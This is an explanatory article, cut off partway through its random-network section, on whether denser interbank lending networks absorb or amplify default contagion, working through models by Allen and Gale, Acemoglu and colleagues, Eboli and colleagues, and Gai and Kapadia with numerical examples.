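# Whether denser financial networks amplify or absorb default contagion

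## How one bank's default reaches others, and what a denser network means

Banks lend to one another, so when one defaults (fails to pay its debts in full), the banks that lent to it lose money. If one of those lenders loses more than it can absorb, it defaults too, and its own lenders lose money in turn. Economists call this chain default contagion. Since about 2000 they have studied it with models that treat banks as the nodes of a network and loans as the links between them. Much of this work is about whether a network with more links stops such chains or spreads them.

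Denser networks have two opposing effects on contagion. When a bank that has borrowed from many lenders defaults, they share the loss, so each loses a small amount that it can probably absorb. But losses spread through the links between banks, so in a dense network a default can reach banks that it would not have reached in a sparser one. The same tension arises wherever many units depend on one another, including populations of AI agents (AI systems that take actions), which may rely on one another's outputs.

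### One loss, followed through a balance sheet

A balance sheet sets what a bank owns against what it owes. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, divides each side in two. The bank owns outside assets, such as bonds and mortgages, and loans to other banks. It owes money to outsiders, chiefly depositors, and to other banks. Whatever remains after subtracting the debts from the assets is its capital buffer, which many papers call equity or net worth:

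capital buffer = outside assets + loans to banks − deposits − debts to banks

A loan between banks is an asset of the lender and a debt of the borrower, so financial trouble at the borrower can reduce the value of the lender's assets. A bank's interbank exposure to another bank is the amount it stands to lose if that bank fails to repay it.

Suppose a bank has 80 in outside assets, including mortgages, and 20 in loans to other banks. It owes 76 to depositors and 20 to other banks, which leaves a buffer of 4 if its mortgages lose value.

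- A loss of 3 shrinks the buffer to 1. The bank still pays everyone.
- A loss of 10 uses up the buffer and leaves 6 uncovered. The lending banks bear that 6: they collect 14 of their 20.
- A loss of 30 uses up the buffer and the whole 20 due to other banks, and the last 6 falls on depositors.

This order assumes that depositors are senior creditors, whom the bank must pay before it pays other banks. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) uses that rule, and the lending banks in its model share whatever is left in proportion to the size of their loans. Seniority hurts the lending banks, but it also caps their loss, which matters a good deal once shocks are large. In the example, they can lose at most 20 on this borrower, however bad its mortgages turn out to be, because depositors bear the rest.

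Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, assume that a lender recovers nothing from a failed bank, because during a crisis nobody knows how much the bank will repay or when. Under their rule, the loss of 10 in the example would cost the lending banks 20 instead of 6. A default can also destroy value because a bank that must sell its investments quickly gets less for them. Acemoglu and colleagues include this cost as well.

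In all of these models, losses pass from borrower to lender. Caccioli distinguishes this channel from two others. In one, lenders bring down a borrower by withdrawing funding, and in the other, banks that hold the same assets all suffer losses when one of them sells. The distinction matters because Caccioli reports that simulations of the borrower-to-lender channel on networks calibrated to real banking data have typically produced little contagion. The models explain how network structure affects this channel, but they do not establish that it was the main one in any actual crisis.

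### Three changes that go by the name of density

Density, or connectivity, usually means the share of possible lending links that exist. Some authors use it to mean how evenly a bank spreads its debt across its lenders. Under either definition, a network can become denser in quite different ways, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from mixing them up.

Suppose the bank above has lent its 20 to four borrowers, 5 to each. Its buffer is 4 throughout, and it recovers nothing from a borrower in default.

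| Change | Borrowers | Loan to each | Total lent | Result when one borrower defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 5 | 20 | The bank fails, 1 short |
| More links, fixed total exposure | 8 | 2.5 | 20 | The bank survives with 1.5 left |
| More links, fixed exposure per link | 8 | 5 | 40 | The bank fails, 1 short, and eight borrowers can now cause this instead of four |
| Larger loans over the same links | 4 | 10 | 40 | The bank fails, 6 short |

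Spreading its loans across more borrowers protects the bank only if total exposure stays fixed, and only if defaults come one at a time. With eight borrowers, the bank survives one default but not two, because two would cost it 5.

Gai and Kapadia fix each bank's total interbank claims and divide them evenly over its links. They chose this case as the most favourable to risk sharing, to show that wide contagion is possible even then. Acemoglu and colleagues also give every bank the same total of interbank claims and debts in the networks they compare, so any difference in fragility must come from the pattern of links and not from banks having grown or borrowed more. These results don't cover what happens when banks add new lending on top of the old, which is often what people mean when they say finance has become more interconnected.

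### Probability and extent

"Safer" can also mean several things: that a first default sets off a wide cascade less often (a lower probability of contagion), that a smaller share of banks fails when it does (a smaller extent), or that the average number of defaults is lower, which combines the two. Gai and Kapadia criticized earlier work for mostly failing to separate probability from extent, and found that extra links can move them in opposite directions.

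Their explanation, which follows from the table, is that when each loan is small, a first default seldom brings down any lender, so cascades rarely start. If one does start, though, a bank with many borrowers has a good chance of having lent to several of the failed banks, and it may survive the first loss but fail at the second or third. According to Caccioli's review, as the average number of borrowers per bank (the average degree) rises from a very low level, the probability of a wide cascade first rises and then falls, while the cascades that do occur keep getting larger.

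An example with invented figures shows how this affects the average. Suppose that in a network of 1,000 banks, one first default in five sets off a cascade that takes down 300 banks. The banks then spread their loans more widely, so that only one first default in twenty sets off a cascade, but that cascade takes down 900. Counting only these cascades, the expected number of failures per first default falls from 60 to 45. If the probability had fallen only to one in ten, the expected number would have risen to 90. So the claim that density "reduces contagion" can be true of the probability of a cascade but false of its size, and whether it is true of the average depends on how much each changes.

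### The case for dense networks

Later authors either built on or attacked the argument in Allen and Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000). Their model has four regions, A to D, each with many identical banks. Some depositors need their money early, and the share who do varies between regions, while the average across all four stays constant. Banks can hold a short asset, which is as good as cash, or a long asset, which pays well at the end but poorly if a bank liquidates it early. Banks insure one another by holding deposits in other regions, so banks in a region with many early withdrawals can draw on their deposits in a region with few.

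Allen and Gale then add a situation to which the banks had assigned zero probability. Three regions have average withdrawals and region A has slightly more, so the system is short of cash. No bank wants to liquidate its long asset, so every bank calls in its deposits elsewhere. These calls cancel out, and region A has to meet the extra withdrawals alone. If its banks can't raise enough cash from the long asset without starting a run, they go bankrupt, and deposits in A are worth less than face value.

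Whether the crisis spreads from A depends on who holds deposits there. In a ring, where each region holds deposits only in the next, region D has its entire interbank deposit, of size z, in A. If D's loss exceeds its buffer (here, the cash it can raise without a run), D fails, then C, then B, with losses accumulating at each step. In a complete network, each region holds z/2 in each of the other three, and the same shock and parameters can leave the crisis confined to A.

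Allen and Gale's formulas imply that more of the loss leaves region A in the complete network than in the ring, because total interbank claims are 50% larger, but the loss is split among three regions. Let L be the gap between the face value of a deposit in A and what A's own assets fetch in liquidation, with z measured against one unit of ordinary deposits per region, and suppose the other regions pay in full. In the ring, D loses zL/(1 + z). In the complete network, each of the other regions loses (z/2)L/(1 + 3z/2). With z = 0.1, D loses about 0.091L in the ring, while each region loses about 0.043L in the complete network, for a total of 0.130L. A buffer between 0.043L and 0.091L therefore saves B, C and D in the complete network but does not save D in the ring. With a buffer below 0.043L, B, C and D would all fail even in the complete network.

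Allen and Gale also consider two separate pairs, A with B and C with D, where a failure in A reaches B at most. Each region holds deposits in exactly one other region, as in the ring, yet four regions fail in the ring and only two in the pairs. The difference depends on whether a chain of claims connects all the regions, which a count of links doesn't show. Allen and Gale accordingly describe the relation between completeness and the size of the crisis as nonmonotonic. They add that banks free to hold deposits everywhere might still choose a ring, so the opportunity to diversify does not guarantee safety. Because the state that causes the crisis has zero probability when the banks make their plans, the comparison concerns only the extent of contagion. Allen and Gale are unambiguous about the third meaning of density, saying that larger deposits over the same links would make the contagion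 worse.

Later papers often cite *Systemic Risk, Interbank Relations and Liquidity Provision by the Central Bank* (Freixas, Parigi and Rochet, 1999) in support of the same view, but it supports that view only partly. In its model, some depositors need to spend their money in another bank's location, and banks extend credit lines to one another to make that possible. One parameter sets how much money flows between banks and a separate table sets where it goes, so the size of the links and their pattern can vary independently. When the authorities close an insolvent bank, a network that spreads credit over all banks is safer than a chain, and with enough banks such a network is always stable.

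The ranking reverses when the insolvent bank stays open. Freixas and colleagues work out a case with three banks, one of which has earned nothing while the other two have earned R per unit invested. When credit is spread evenly, deposits end up worth 2/5 of R at the insolvent bank and 4/5 at each of the others. In a chain, they are worth 3/7 at the insolvent bank and 5/7 and 6/7 at the other two. The chain counts as more resilient here because depositors at the insolvent bank, who are the worst off, have slightly less reason to run. But its worst-hit solvent bank is worse off than either solvent bank under even spreading (5/7 against 4/5). The deposits total 2R in both networks, so which network looks better depends on whom one chooses to protect.

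### The case against

Other economists came to see links between banks mainly as a way for shocks to spread. In *Réseau interbancaire et crise de liquidité*, Vivier-Lirimont (2006) found that relations between banks can turn a small, isolated liquidity shock into a systemic crisis. Acemoglu and colleagues credit Vivier-Lirimont with the argument that collapse becomes more likely as a bank's number of counterparties grows.

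*Network Formation in the Presence of Contagious Risk*, by Blume, Easley and colleagues, presents the starkest version, in which failure spreads like an infection. Each node fails on its own with some small probability, and each link then passes failure on with probability p, however many links the node has. A failed node with k links brings down about pk neighbours, so once k exceeds 1/p, each failure causes more than one further failure on average. If p is 0.05, this threshold is around 20 links per node. Above it, the links that transmit failure join up into a large cluster, and each node's chance of failing rises abruptly.

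This model does not split losses among links. Adding a link at fixed strength leaves the existing links as dangerous as before, so more links can only mean more failure. Gai and Kapadia cite loss splitting as a main difference between their approach and most models of epidemics. Another is that a person's risk of catching a disease from one neighbour does not depend on the health of the other neighbours, whereas a bank that has already lost money on one borrower is more likely to fail when another defaults. The two camps were largely answering different questions, since Allen and Gale halved each claim as they added links, while Blume and colleagues kept the strength of each link fixed. Both do find an advantage in small closed groups. Blume and colleagues found that nodes in such groups can safely hold slightly more links than nodes that link at random, for much the same reason that Allen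 and Gale's separate pairs contain a crisis.

Brusco and Castiglionesi (2005), in *Liquidity Coinsurance, Moral Hazard and Financial Contagion*, also reached an unfavourable conclusion about denser networks, but for a different reason, using a model close to Allen and Gale's. Their banks can secretly put depositors' money into a gamble with a lower expected return than the safe investment. Owners with enough of their own capital at stake don't gamble. But banks that insure one another against withdrawals can commit more money to long-term investment, which leaves their capital small relative to that investment and makes gambling attractive. More interbank deposits then make contagion more likely because they make the first default more likely, whereas Allen and Gale took that default as given. Depositors are still better off on average, because they gain more from the insurance than they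 lose in the occasional crisis.

### Haldane's conjecture

In April 2009, seven months after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England proposed that both camps were right, each within limits. In *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009) conjectured that links absorb shocks within a certain range and amplify them beyond it, with a sharp tipping point between the two. Such a system is called robust-yet-fragile because it withstands most shocks but collapses widely under a few. Haldane took the idea from research on ecosystems, epidemics and engineered networks, and cited early banking models that behaved this way, including Gai and Kapadia's and the simulated banking systems of Nier and co-authors. Recent history seemed to fit the idea, since the financial system had come through a decade of wars, oil shocks and the dotcom crash before losses on subprime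 mortgages, modest by global standards, brought on a crisis.

That history is only suggestive, because many things besides density changed over the period. Haldane's own figures show that between 1985 and 2005 the financial links among 18 countries became both more numerous and larger relative to the countries' output, growing roughly sixfold. All the changes in the table therefore happened together, not just the protective one. Haldane also did not specify which quantity has to stay within range. It could be the size of the shock, the number of links or the size of capital buffers, and each reading leads to a different model. Acemoglu and colleagues took it to be the size and number of shocks, and they proved the conjecture for networks with equal total exposures.

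## Splitting one bank's loss among many lenders: small and large shocks

Acemoglu and colleagues proved Haldane's conjecture in a model small enough to work through by hand. It has n equal banks and three dates. At the first date, the banks lend to one another and invest in projects. At the second, each project pays a short-term return and all debts fall due. If a bank still holds its project at the third date, the project pays a further return, A. Banks can't borrow against A, so a bank that is short of money at the second date can't use it to pay its debts.

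Each bank owes v to senior creditors and y to other banks, and other banks owe it y in total. Its short-term return is normally a, which exceeds v. A shock of size ε cuts one bank's return to a − ε, which is too little to pay even the senior creditors unless other banks pay what they owe. Because a bank's claims on other banks equal its debts to them, its capital buffer at the second date is a − v.

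The payment rule is the one from the earlier balance-sheet example, with senior creditors first and then lending banks in proportion to their loans:

payment to other banks = return + payments received − v, but never below 0 or above y

A bank that pays less than y is in default and must sell its project early. Acemoglu and colleagues start with the case where an early sale brings in nothing, so each default destroys A. Each bank's ability to pay depends on what the others pay it, so all the payments must be solved for together. This payment rule extends one that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001, and it has exactly one solution except in knife-edge cases.

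The results turn on a threshold for the size of the shock:

ε* = n(a − v)

This is the sum of all the banks' buffers, including the buffer of the bank that takes the shock (the hit bank). Acemoglu and colleagues compare networks by the number of defaults that follow a given shock, on average and in the worst case. Their results therefore cover the extent of contagion but not its probability.

### A worked example with ten banks

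Let n = 10, a = 12, v = 11 and y = 20. Each buffer is then 1, and ε* is 10. Consider three arrangements of the same debts. In the complete network, each bank owes 20/9 to each of the other nine. In the ring, each bank owes all 20 to the next bank. In the third arrangement, the banks form two separate groups of five, and each bank owes 5 to each of the other four in its group.

Start with a shock of 5.5, which leaves the hit bank with a return of 6.5.

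- **Complete network.** The hit bank collects 20 from other banks, so it has 26.5. It pays 11 to senior creditors and the remaining 15.5 to other banks, 4.5 less than it owes. Its nine lenders lose 0.5 each and survive. There is one default.
- **Ring.** The hit bank again pays 15.5, but to a single lender. That lender has 12 + 15.5 = 27.5, pays 11 to senior creditors and passes on 16.5. The next three banks pass on 17.5, 18.5 and 19.5, because each failing bank's buffer takes 1 off the shortfall. The sixth bank has 31.5 against debts of 31 and survives. Five banks default.
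- **Two groups.** If the other four members of its group paid in full, the hit bank would be 4.5 short and each of them would lose 1.125, more than its buffer. So they default too, which leaves the hit bank with less to pay them. In the end the hit bank pays other banks nothing, and the other four pay 4 each, 1 to every member of the group. Each of those four has 12 + 3 = 15, of which 11 goes to senior creditors. The hit bank has 6.5 + 4 = 10.5, so its senior creditors lose 0.5. Five banks default, and the other group loses nothing.

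A shock of 11 leaves the hit bank with a return of 1, and the bank pays other banks nothing in any of the three networks.

- **Complete network.** Each of the other nine banks pays 9 of the 20 it owes, 1 to every bank. It has 12 + 8 = 20 and owes 11 of that to senior creditors. The hit bank has 1 + 9 = 10, so its senior creditors lose 1. All ten banks default.
- **Ring.** The bank after the hit bank has only its return of 12, so it passes on 1. The next passes on 2, and so on up to 9, which reaches the hit bank and again leaves its senior creditors 1 short. All ten banks default.
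- **Two groups.** The other four members pay 4 each, as before. The hit bank has 1 + 4 = 5, so its senior creditors lose 6. Five banks default.

The table adds two more shock sizes. Brackets give the loss to the hit bank's senior creditors.

| Shock | Complete network | Ring | Two groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1 default (0) | 2 defaults (0) | 1 default (0) |
| 5.5 | 1 default (0) | 5 defaults (0) | 5 defaults (0.5) |
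| 9.5 | 1 default (0) | 9 defaults (0) | 5 defaults (4.5) |
| 11 | 10 defaults (1) | 10 defaults (1) | 5 defaults (6) |

In the complete network, the number of defaults jumps from one to ten as the shock passes 10. This is a phase transition in the size of the shock, with the links held fixed. An abrupt change can also occur as the number of links varies. The groups have a threshold of 5, the sum of five buffers, so they do worse than the complete network for shocks between 5 and 10.

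### Two places for a loss to go

Buffers absorb part of the shock, and senior creditors bear the rest. In the complete network, a shock of 11 uses up ten buffers and costs senior creditors 1. If the network is split into two groups, the same shock uses up five buffers and costs senior creditors 6.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe two shock absorbers, the buffers of other banks and the hit bank's senior creditors. They find that the complete network relies more on the buffers, and less on senior creditors, than any other network does. Splitting the loss evenly uses every bank's buffer, which is enough to absorb a shock smaller than ε*, but a larger shock exhausts them all. If the banks are divided into separate groups, the loss can't reach buffers outside the hit bank's group, so that bank's senior creditors bear what those buffers would have absorbed.

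Dividing the banks into groups therefore saves five of them partly at depositors' expense. Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare by adding up everyone's returns, so a unit lost by a depositor counts the same as a unit lost by a bank's owner. By this measure, the groups do better because five projects don't have to be sold. A government that insures deposits might not weigh depositors' and owners' losses equally.

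Good returns at other banks do little to offset the loss, because a bank that does well still pays only what it owes. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast this with linear models of suppliers and customers, where gains and losses cancel and a ring is as stable as any other regular pattern.

### Below the threshold

Proposition 4 shows that for shocks smaller than ε*, the ring is the worst network and the complete network the best, provided that interbank debts are large enough. Moving some of each bank's debt from its single lender in the ring to all the others equally never makes the network worse.

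A bank can fail without bringing down others even if it has fewer than the maximum of nine lenders. After the shock of 5.5, the hit bank is 4.5 short and each lender can lose 1, so the bank fails alone as long as no lender holds more than about 22% of its interbank debt. Five equal lenders would be enough. In the groups of five, each bank has only four lenders with 25% each, which is slightly too much. A bank needs all nine lenders only for shocks above 9.

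A more even split isn't always safer, either. By Proposition 5, spreading the debts that failing banks owe to surviving banks more evenly over the survivors can't increase defaults, as long as the debts among failing banks stay the same and the hit bank can pay its senior creditors. But evening out other debts can increase defaults, as an example from Acemoglu and colleagues shows. Suppose the ten banks are on a circle, each borrows from both neighbours, and one is hit by a shock of 3.2. If every bank splits its debts equally, both neighbours of the hit bank fail, each short by only 0.2. If the banks instead form pairs, so that each owes 60% to its partner and 40% to its other neighbour, the hit bank's partner fails, but the other neighbour loses exactly 1 and survives. The uneven split causes two defaults instead of three because it sends more of the loss to a bank that fails under either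 split.

### Above the threshold

By Proposition 6, when the shock is larger than ε* and debts are again large enough, every bank defaults in both the complete network and the ring, so no network does worse. A network that contains a group of banks with sufficiently weak ties to the rest does strictly better than either.

The groups don't have to be completely separate, and the proof indicates roughly how weak the ties between them must be. A group survives a collapse outside it if no member has lent more to outsiders than its own buffer, because each member can then lose all of those loans and still pay its own debts. In the ten-bank example, every bank could lend 1 of its 20, or 5%, to the other group without undoing the protection.

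Under Proposition 7, once the shock exceeds ε*, spreading the hit bank's debts more evenly never reduces the number of defaults and may increase it.

This matters for rules that limit how much one bank may lend to another, such as those in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. These rules push banks to spread their loans, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn that limits designed for small shocks may be counterproductive if shocks are large. *Liability Concentration and Systemic Losses in Financial Networks* is more favourable to such limits. It distinguishes between "balancing" and "unbalancing" networks, in which concentrating debts has different effects on losses. The network formed by the banking sectors of eight European countries was persistently unbalancing or close to it, which the paper takes as support for limits on single exposures.

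### How large the debts have to be

So far the total that each bank owes other banks has stayed fixed at y. If y rises because all interbank debts grow by the same factor, the number of defaults never falls, whatever the pattern of links (Proposition 3).

The proof also shows that larger debts between banks do harm only when the hit bank cannot pay its senior creditors in full. In the complete network, a shock of 5.5 still lets it pay them in full, and it falls 4.5 short whether it owes other banks 20 or 40. Once senior creditors are losing money, other banks receive nothing and lose the full amount the hit bank owed them, so raising y raises their loss.

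If y is 8 instead of 20 and the shock is again 11, the hit bank's nine lenders in the complete network lose 8/9 each. This is less than their buffers, so all nine survive. The hit bank's senior creditors lose 2. In the ring, eight banks fail. The complete network is now much safer than the ring, even though the shock is above ε*.

The reversal in Proposition 6 therefore needs a second condition, y > (n − 1)(a − v), which means that each bank's interbank debts must exceed the combined buffers of all the other banks. This is easy to satisfy with ten banks and thin buffers, but hard otherwise. If buffers were a tenth of assets at the second date, a bank's total debts would be nine times its buffer, so its interbank debts could not meet the condition in a system of ten or more banks. No single default could then bring down the complete network. The requirement that a shock be smaller than a also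 makes the reversal harder to get in larger systems, because ε* grows with the number of banks.

The payment rule doesn't allow banks to cancel debts they owe each other, and allowing this would weaken the result further. In the complete network, every pair of banks owes each other equal amounts, so cancelling these debts would leave no exposures, and the bank hit by a shock would fail alone, whatever the shock's size.

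### Several shocks at once

A large banking system is more likely to pass the threshold through several shocks than through one. If p banks each suffer a shock of size ε, the threshold for each shock falls to

n(a − v)/p

and Proposition 9 carries the main results over. Two shocks of 5.5 hit the ten banks for a total of 11. Each would be harmless to the other banks of the complete network on its own, but together they bring down all ten.

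In the two groups of five, five banks fail if both shocks hit the same group, and all ten fail if one shock hits each group. When the shocked banks are chosen at random, both shocks hit the same group in four cases out of nine. The average is therefore about 7.8 defaults, against 10 in the complete network, but the worst case is the same. Proposition 9 is accordingly limited to the claim that some weakly linked network does better on average.

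With several shocks, the ring can also have fewer failures than the complete network, provided interbank debts are of intermediate size. Suppose y is 5.2 and two banks suffer shocks of 11 each. All ten banks fail in the complete network, but only seven fail in the ring if the two hit banks are neighbours. The losses from one hit bank's default then fall mostly on another bank that was already failing, and on that bank's senior creditors. Senior creditors lose a total of 14.8 in the ring and 12 in the complete network. If the hit banks are on opposite sides of the ring, all ten banks fail there too, so the ring again has fewer failures only on average.

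### Predicting which banks fail

For networks between these extremes, Acemoglu and colleagues introduce a measure of how close each bank is to the hit bank. The harmonic distance from bank i to the hit bank j is

m(i,j) = 1 + the sum, over every bank k except j, of [(k's debt to i)/y] × m(k,j)

with m(j,j) = 0. There is a simple way to read this. Start at bank i and keep moving from a lender to one of its borrowers, choosing each borrower with a probability proportional to the size of the loan. The harmonic distance is the average number of moves it takes to reach j.

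After the shock of 11 in the worked example, each of the other banks paid its harmonic distance from the hit bank multiplied by the buffer of 1. That came to 9 each in the complete network, 1 to 9 around the ring, and 4 each in the hit bank's group. Under Proposition 8, when the hit bank fails to pay its senior creditors in full, any bank whose distance is below y/(a − v) defaults. Here that cutoff is 20. The largest distance in a network of n banks is at least n − 1, and the complete network and the ring tie for worst because their largest distance is exactly n − 1.

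The cutoff doesn't settle every case. Suppose the ten banks sit on a circle and each owes half its debts to each neighbour. In either direction around the circle, the banks' distances from the hit bank are 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25. After a shock of 11, the four banks at distances 9 and 16 fail, as the proposition guarantees. The two at 21 also fail, because they lose more from their neighbours' defaults than their buffers can absorb. The three farthest banks survive, though two of them have losses exactly equal to their buffers. Seven banks default in total, compared with ten in the one-way ring.

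A second measure, the bottleneck parameter, describes the whole network. Each way of splitting the banks into two sets gives a value, which is the total one set owes the other, as a multiple of y, divided by the product of the sizes of the two sets. The parameter is the smallest of these values. It is 1/9 for the complete network, which is the maximum, 0.04 for the two-way ring, and 0 for separate groups. For networks in which each pair of banks owes each other equal amounts, Acemoglu and colleagues show that a large shock makes every bank default when the parameter is high enough and leaves at least one surviving when it is low enough. The parameter is better for ranking networks than for predicting defaults. For the two-way ring, their formula places the largest harmonic distance, which is 25, between 1.25 and 1,000.

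Acemoglu and colleagues suggested that regulators should identify the most dangerous banks by harmonic distance instead of standard measures of a bank's importance in a network. Fukker (2017), in *Harmonic distances and systemic stability in heterogeneous interbank networks*, tested this on banks of unequal size. Fukker simulated 1,000 networks of 50 banks for each of several settings, made each bank fail in turn, and compared the resulting losses with each measure. The average correlation between losses and harmonic distance (inverted, so that closer banks score higher) was between 0.41 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for the total of a bank's interbank loans and debts. In complete networks, harmonic distance had almost no relation to losses. It did about as well as the best standard measures only after Fukker averaged the results over many networks.

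Fukker gives two reasons. First, most of the losses in the typical simulation were direct losses on the failed bank's debts, which its total debts already measure. Second, the theory concerns cases in which one failure can bring down every other bank, which Fukker did not see even in the complete networks. That fits the conditions above, because harmonic distance comes from the large-shock case, which requires large interbank debts as well as a large shock.

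### When a failing bank can sell its project

The jump from one default to ten depends partly on the assumption that an early sale brings in nothing. Suppose instead that a bank can recover a fraction ζ of the project's value and can sell as much of the project as necessary. There are then two thresholds instead of one, n(a − v) + ζA and n(a − v) + nζA (Proposition 10). The complete network is still the best for shocks below the lower threshold and still among the worst for shocks above the higher one.

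In the ten-bank example with ζA = 0.1, the thresholds are 10.1 and 11. After a shock of 10.5, the nine other banks in the complete network stay solvent, but each has to sell about 44% of its project. Including the hit bank's project, the total loss equals five whole projects, the same as the two groups lose through five defaults. Between the thresholds, the damage in the complete network rises steadily from one project to ten as the shock grows. With no recovery, it would jump from one to ten at a shock of 10.

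The smoothing depends on banks being able to sell part of a project. If a bank can sell only the whole project, the jump returns at the lower threshold (Proposition 11). A loan book or a bond portfolio is easier to sell in pieces than a half-built factory, so real banks probably fall between the two cases.

### Unequal banks

Proposition 12 covers only large shocks and allows banks to differ in size while keeping the proportions of their balance sheets the same. Suppose one of the ten banks is three times as large as each of the others. The buffers then add up to 12. A loss of that size is all of a small bank's normal return but only a third of the large bank's, so the large bank can pass the threshold with a much smaller setback relative to its size. Whether every other bank then fails depends on a version of harmonic distance that adjusts for size. Enlarging a bank other than the one hit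 by the shock protects the others but leaves that bank more exposed to contagion as it grows relative to the rest.

This extension keeps the model's main mechanism but doesn't show that the small-shock ranking holds when banks differ. Simulations in *On Global Stability of Financial Networks* (2012) give some reason to doubt that it does. Sparser networks were more stable when all banks had equal outside assets, but denser networks were more stable when a few banks were much larger than the rest, especially when the differences were greatest. The set-up differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues, so the results don't directly contradict theirs, but they suggest that assuming equal size can affect which networks appear more stable.

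### First and last thresholds in rings, stars and complete networks

The assumption that depositors are repaid before lending banks matters even more. *Connectivity, centralisation and ‘robustness-yet-fragility’ of interbank networks* (Eboli, Ozel and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which the two rank equally, so depositors bear part of the loss at every default.

Applying that rule to the ten banks and the shock of 11 changes the ranking completely. The hit bank owes 31 and is 10 short. Other banks hold 20/31 of its debts, so together they lose about 6.45.

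| Who is paid first | Complete network | Ring | Two groups of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Senior creditors | 10 defaults | 10 defaults | 5 defaults |
| Nobody: all creditors rank equally | 1 default | 4 defaults | 5 defaults |

With equal ranking, each lender in the complete network loses about 0.72 and survives. The loss shrinks quickly as it passes around the ring because depositors take a share at each step. The complete network still has a tipping point, but at a total loss of about 15, which is more than any one of these banks can lose on its outside investments. Seniority therefore affects how large a shock the phase transition requires, but it doesn't create the transition.

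Eboli and colleagues locate the transition using two contagion thresholds. The first is the smallest shock that causes any bank to default through losses on other banks, and the last is the smallest shock that brings down every bank. The two thresholds coincide in a complete network. They also coincide in a star, where one bank at the centre exchanges deposits with all the others, if the shock includes enough losses at the centre to bring it down. If the shock hits only outer banks, the centre can fail first, and the remaining outer banks fail together at a higher threshold. In a one-way ring the two thresholds are far apart, so small shocks cause some contagion but only a very large one brings down every bank.

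Eboli and colleagues say that Acemoglu and colleagues also found this resilience in rings. But in the 2015 model, the ring is more resilient than the complete network only when there are several shocks and interbank debts are medium-sized. When debts are large, a single large shock makes the entire ring collapse.

To study the cases in between, Eboli and colleagues simulated 64 equal banks with buffers of 10% of assets and interbank debts equal to 40% of deposits. They started from a one-way ring and gave each bank one more lender and one more borrower at a time until the network was complete. For each network, they wiped out the outside assets of one random bank, then two, and so on up to 64, and repeated this with 1,000 random draws. The complete network collapsed once the shock hit 30 banks, while the ring collapsed at a median of 58.

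The first and last thresholds converged quickly as the number of lenders per bank rose from 1 to about 20, and slowly after that. With 32 lenders each, roughly half the possible links, shocks below 35% of outside assets caused no contagion, while shocks above 45% caused widespread collapse. Much of the complete network's robust-yet-fragile behaviour thus appears well before the network is complete. By contrast, when Eboli and colleagues centralised a network by turning a two-way ring into a star in 63 steps, the thresholds began to converge noticeably only in about the last 20 steps.

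The one-way ring was also unrepresentative of sparse networks in general. In that ring, small shocks nearly doubled the number of defaults. When each bank had two lenders, further defaults exceeded 70% of the number of banks originally hit only if the shock was larger than a third of all outside assets. This is a reason not to extend Proposition 4, in which the ring is the worst network for small shocks, to every network with few links.

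These shocks are enormous, since 30 of 64 banks would have to lose all their outside assets before the complete network failed. But the simulations leave out bankruptcy costs and forced sales at low prices, both of which would lower the thresholds.

Eboli and colleagues then used the simulations to compare two ways of making large shocks less damaging. Studies of national banking systems typically find a core of large banks with about 55% to 65% of the possible links between them. In a simulated network of similar density, cutting each bank's lenders from 40 to 20 reduced the further defaults from large shocks by only about a tenth, and made the network more fragile to medium shocks. Cutting interbank debts from 60% of deposits to 40% made large shocks much less damaging, and at 20% little contagion remained. This agrees with Proposition 3. Smaller interbank debts also have a drawback, since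 banks lend to one another partly to cover unexpected withdrawals, and Eboli and colleagues note that nobody yet understands this trade-off well.

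## Chains of vulnerable banks in random networks

Rings and complete networks are easy to analyse, but real lending networks are irregular, and regulators seldom know exactly who has lent to whom. Gai and Kapadia therefore model the pattern of loans as random. They let one randomly chosen bank in a large network default, then calculate how often the default spreads widely and how many banks fail when it does. They circulated the model in 2008 and published it in 2010.

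Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, had already worked out the mechanism for a different problem, in which people take up a new technology or fashion once a certain fraction of their neighbours have done so. Because the threshold is a fraction, each neighbour has less influence on a person who has many. Similarly, when a bank divides a fixed amount of lending among many borrowers, each borrower matters less to it. Gai and Kapadia replaced people with banks, gave each link a direction from borrower to lender, and derived the threshold from the bank's balance sheet.

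### Banks that one default can bring down

Measure everything as a percentage of a bank's total assets. Each bank has a capital buffer K and has lent a total of A to other banks, in equal parts to j borrowers. A is the same however many borrowers the bank has, so total exposure is fixed. A lender recovers nothing from a borrower in default, so one default costs it A/j. It fails if that is more than K, or equivalently if

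K/A < 1/j

Gai and Kapadia call a bank that meets this condition vulnerable and any other bank safe. In their benchmark K is 4 and A is 20, so K/A is 0.2. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5 to each and fails if one of them defaults, while a bank with six has lent about 3.3 to each and survives. Banks with one to four borrowers are therefore vulnerable. If a bank has exactly five, the loss equals its buffer, and this tie affects the results.

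A safe bank can still fail if enough of its borrowers default. The bank with six borrowers survives one default but not two. But early in a cascade, a bank in a large random network with few links per bank is very unlikely to be hit by two defaults, because two failed banks seldom share a lender. A cascade therefore has to begin by spreading from one vulnerable bank to another, and it can go far only if enough vulnerable banks have lent to one another.

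### Why contagion needs a middling number of links

Suppose every possible loan exists independently with the same small probability. The number of borrowers per bank and the number of lenders per bank then each follow a Poisson distribution. Both have the same mean z, the average degree, because every loan has one borrower and one lender.

Now pick a bank that has failed and look at one of its lenders. That lender has at least one borrower, the failed bank, plus a Poisson number of others. It is vulnerable if it has at most three others. Since a failed bank has z lenders on average, the number of vulnerable lenders it brings down is on average

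R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3)

If R is below 1, each round of defaults is smaller than the one before, so the chain dies out. If R is above 1, the chain can keep growing, and the vulnerable banks include a connected cluster that makes up a sizeable share of the network.

Gai and Kapadia state the condition for any distribution of links. Let p(j,k) be the share of banks with j borrowers and k lenders, and v(j) the probability that a bank with j borrowers is vulnerable. Wide contagion is possible when

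the sum of j × k × v(j) × p(j,k) over all j and k is greater than z

The factor j is included because a bank with many borrowers has many incoming links, so a default is more likely to reach it. The factor k counts the lenders that the bank's own default would endanger. With Poisson links and a limit of four, dividing both sides by z gives R > 1.

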